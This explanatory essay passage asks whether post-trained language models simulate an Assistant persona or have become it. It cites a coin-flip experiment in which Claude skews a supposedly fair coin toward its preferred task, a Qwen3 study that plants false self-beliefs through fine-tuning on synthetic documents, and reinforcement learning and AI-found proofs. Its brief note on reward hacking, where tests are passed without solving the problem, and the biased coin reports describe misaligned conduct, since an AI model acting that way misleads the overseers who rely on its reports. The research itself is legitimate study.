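A coin-flip experiment gave a different result. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign one of two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues the user's words. In one version, where heads meant an easy probability question and tails meant a harmful programming task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the preferred task across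 50 versions, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

A pure predictor should give a fair coin equal odds of heads and tails, even when one outcome favours the Assistant. Post-training had therefore done more than specify which character the network should play. One explanation is that the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. Another is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network generates. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* calls it "persona dominance" when the Assistant's character comes to influence the model more broadly.

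### The objection from reinforcement learning

The picture of a language model as simulating a character may be less apt after heavy reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random settings can learn superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. These networks had no pretraining, so their goal-directed behaviour can't come from characters learned during it. A language model that undergoes enough reinforcement learning may acquire some goal-directed behaviour in the same way.

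Anthropic replies that a pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue all sorts of goals. Adapting this ability is probably easier than building a new one, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This argument is plausible for conversations, where a good answer is something a helpful person might write. It is weaker for tasks unlike anything in human text, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

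Experiments give conflicting evidence about how much post-training teaches a model. Anthropic cites work by Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Anthropic's informal impression, formed before the systems of late 2026, was that the theory had not become less useful during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year.

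### Whether Qwen3 predicts itself

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) tested this more directly on an open model from Alibaba. If the network only predicts what the character Qwen3 would write, it should reproduce the character's errors even when it contains the correct information. If post-training has instead made the network and the character the same, the network should use everything it has learned to pursue the character's aims, such as being honest and preventing harm.

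To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers gave the model false information about itself. They generated about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, which described Qwen3 as holding a particular false belief and stated that the belief was false. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly believed lipoic acid plays no part in how a certain enzyme works. None of the documents showed Qwen3 answering a question as if it held the belief. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these documents, mixed with twice as many ordinary web documents.

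They then asked 16 questions, four times each. Half were about what Qwen3 believes, and half were about the fact itself. They repeated the questions with different system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. In some, they told the model it was Qwen3. In one they told it that it was Claude, and in another they asked it to role-play Qwen3. They also asked the questions without a system prompt. Another language model scored the answers. If the documents had simply confused the model about lipoic acid, it should have made the same mistake when told it was Claude.

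After fine-tuning, the model described Qwen3's belief correctly under every prompt. As expected of a predictor, it gave the false answer about lipoic acid more often as Qwen3 than as Claude, and most often when role-playing, but the effect was only moderate. The effect was much smaller when the error could hurt someone, as with a false belief about the conditions in which a toxic gas forms. Among harmless beliefs, the model hardly adopted one about haemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often when answering as Claude as when answering as Qwen3.

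The model did not adopt the false beliefs at all when the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training it on them. It could still report the claims in the documents about Qwen3.

Another experiment tested whether the character withholds what the network has learned. The researchers trained the model on facts from 2025 and on the information that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the network predicted Qwen3 faithfully, it should have declined to answer questions about those facts. It declined 17% of the time when role-playing, 5% or 6% when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3, 2% as Claude and never without a system prompt. Before it learned the facts, it had declined 36% to 56% of the time. Whether the model answered therefore depended much more on whether it had learned the facts than on whether Qwen3 was supposed to know them.

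The researchers concluded that the model sometimes behaves like a predictor but is mostly well described as just Qwen3. They considered this a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible.

Both halves of the finding have other possible explanations. The model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as the documents described, which would make it look more like a predictor than it is. The longest system prompt also included an instruction to acknowledge that Qwen3's knowledge ended in January 2025, so some of those refusals may have come from following the prompt. A reader commenting on *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* suggests that post-training may directly suppress false statements. A predictor would then seem to have merged with its character when it had only lost the ability to make that character's mistakes. The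 reader recommends testing personality traits that training is unlikely to have suppressed. The researchers ran a few such tests. For example, after training on documents about Qwen3's fondness for the name "Thorne", the model used the name more often as Qwen3.

For ordinary facts, then, this assistant usually answers with what the network has learned, even when its character isn't supposed to know it. That removes one obstacle to getting information out, but it doesn't help with a question whose answer the network has never computed.

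### What feedback adds

Reinforcement learning can help with such questions because its data include the results of the model's own attempts. For a problem with a checkable answer, a typical training step goes as follows:

1. The model generates several attempts at the problem.
2. A checker, such as a program that runs code or verifies a proof, gives each attempt a score r.
3. Training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

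Log loss pulls a model towards text that somebody recorded. Here nobody needs to have recorded a solution, because the model learns from text that it generated itself. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model's probabilities p. The best probabilities under the combined objective are

π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) e^(r(y)/β),

where x is the problem and y is an attempt. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the score taking the place of evidence.

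In the earlier example, 70% of writers get a question wrong in the same way, so a model imitating them is right 30% of the time. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β is 0.2. The formula then multiplies the weight of the right answer by about 148, and the model becomes right about 98% of the time. The checker supplied the information about which answer is correct, which the frequencies of the writers' answers could not provide.

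Feedback can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a million, the same reward raises it to only about 0.015%, and in practice the model would probably never produce it during training. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, when both outcomes are equally likely, and only about 0.00002 bits when one attempt in a million succeeds. Pretraining is valuable here because it makes useful attempts common enough for feedback to improve them. Practice on easier problems can then teach methods, such as checking a step and going back, that also work on harder ones.

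Feedback also provides a kind of evidence that records may lack. A model that runs a program and receives the output learns the result of its own action, much as someone could turn on one of the two lamps to learn how they are connected.

The method depends on the quality of the checker. If a program can pass its tests without solving the problem, training may reward cheating, and if the persona selection model is right, this could affect the model's behaviour well beyond coding. Many questions have no reliable checker. Mathematics is unusually well suited to the method because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, regardless of who wrote it or how unlikely it seemed.

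### A proof that no document contained

For centuries people thought that multiplying two n-by-n matrices required about n³ multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts how Volker Strassen, who had reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, found in 1969 that seven are enough. Larger matrices can be multiplied the same way by repeatedly splitting each into four blocks. Using seven multiplications instead of eight at each stage lowers the exponent from log₂ 8, which is 3, to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By 2026, further work had lowered it to about 2.37.

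On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them a method with an exponent of at most 9/4. Three weeks later, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying tables with 10,000 rows takes about 1 billion steps, compared with 3 billion for the previous record and 100 million if the conjecture had been true.

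This answer could not have come from text written before the discovery, since the best published methods were slower and the standard conjecture was wrong. For some other AI proofs, it is less clear whether the answer could have come from training text. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on problems related to one that OpenAI's model solved in September. Buckmaster had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, asked whether the model had trained on them, and says he got no answer.

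The matrix result shows that a trained system can go beyond everything its sources wrote, but not that prediction alone would have been enough. OpenAI estimates that its results took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason productively for that long, and a base model continuing a mathematics paper has no such training. OpenAI attempted many problems and published the results that seemed to succeed, so selection also contributed.

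Researchers could find out how much prediction contributed by giving the base model the same problems, amount of computation and means of checking proofs. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include such a comparison. The base model might occasionally produce a correct proof, since it has learned from a lot of mathematics. But it would probably assign a higher probability to an argument for the conjecture, so something other than prediction would have to pick out the correct proof.
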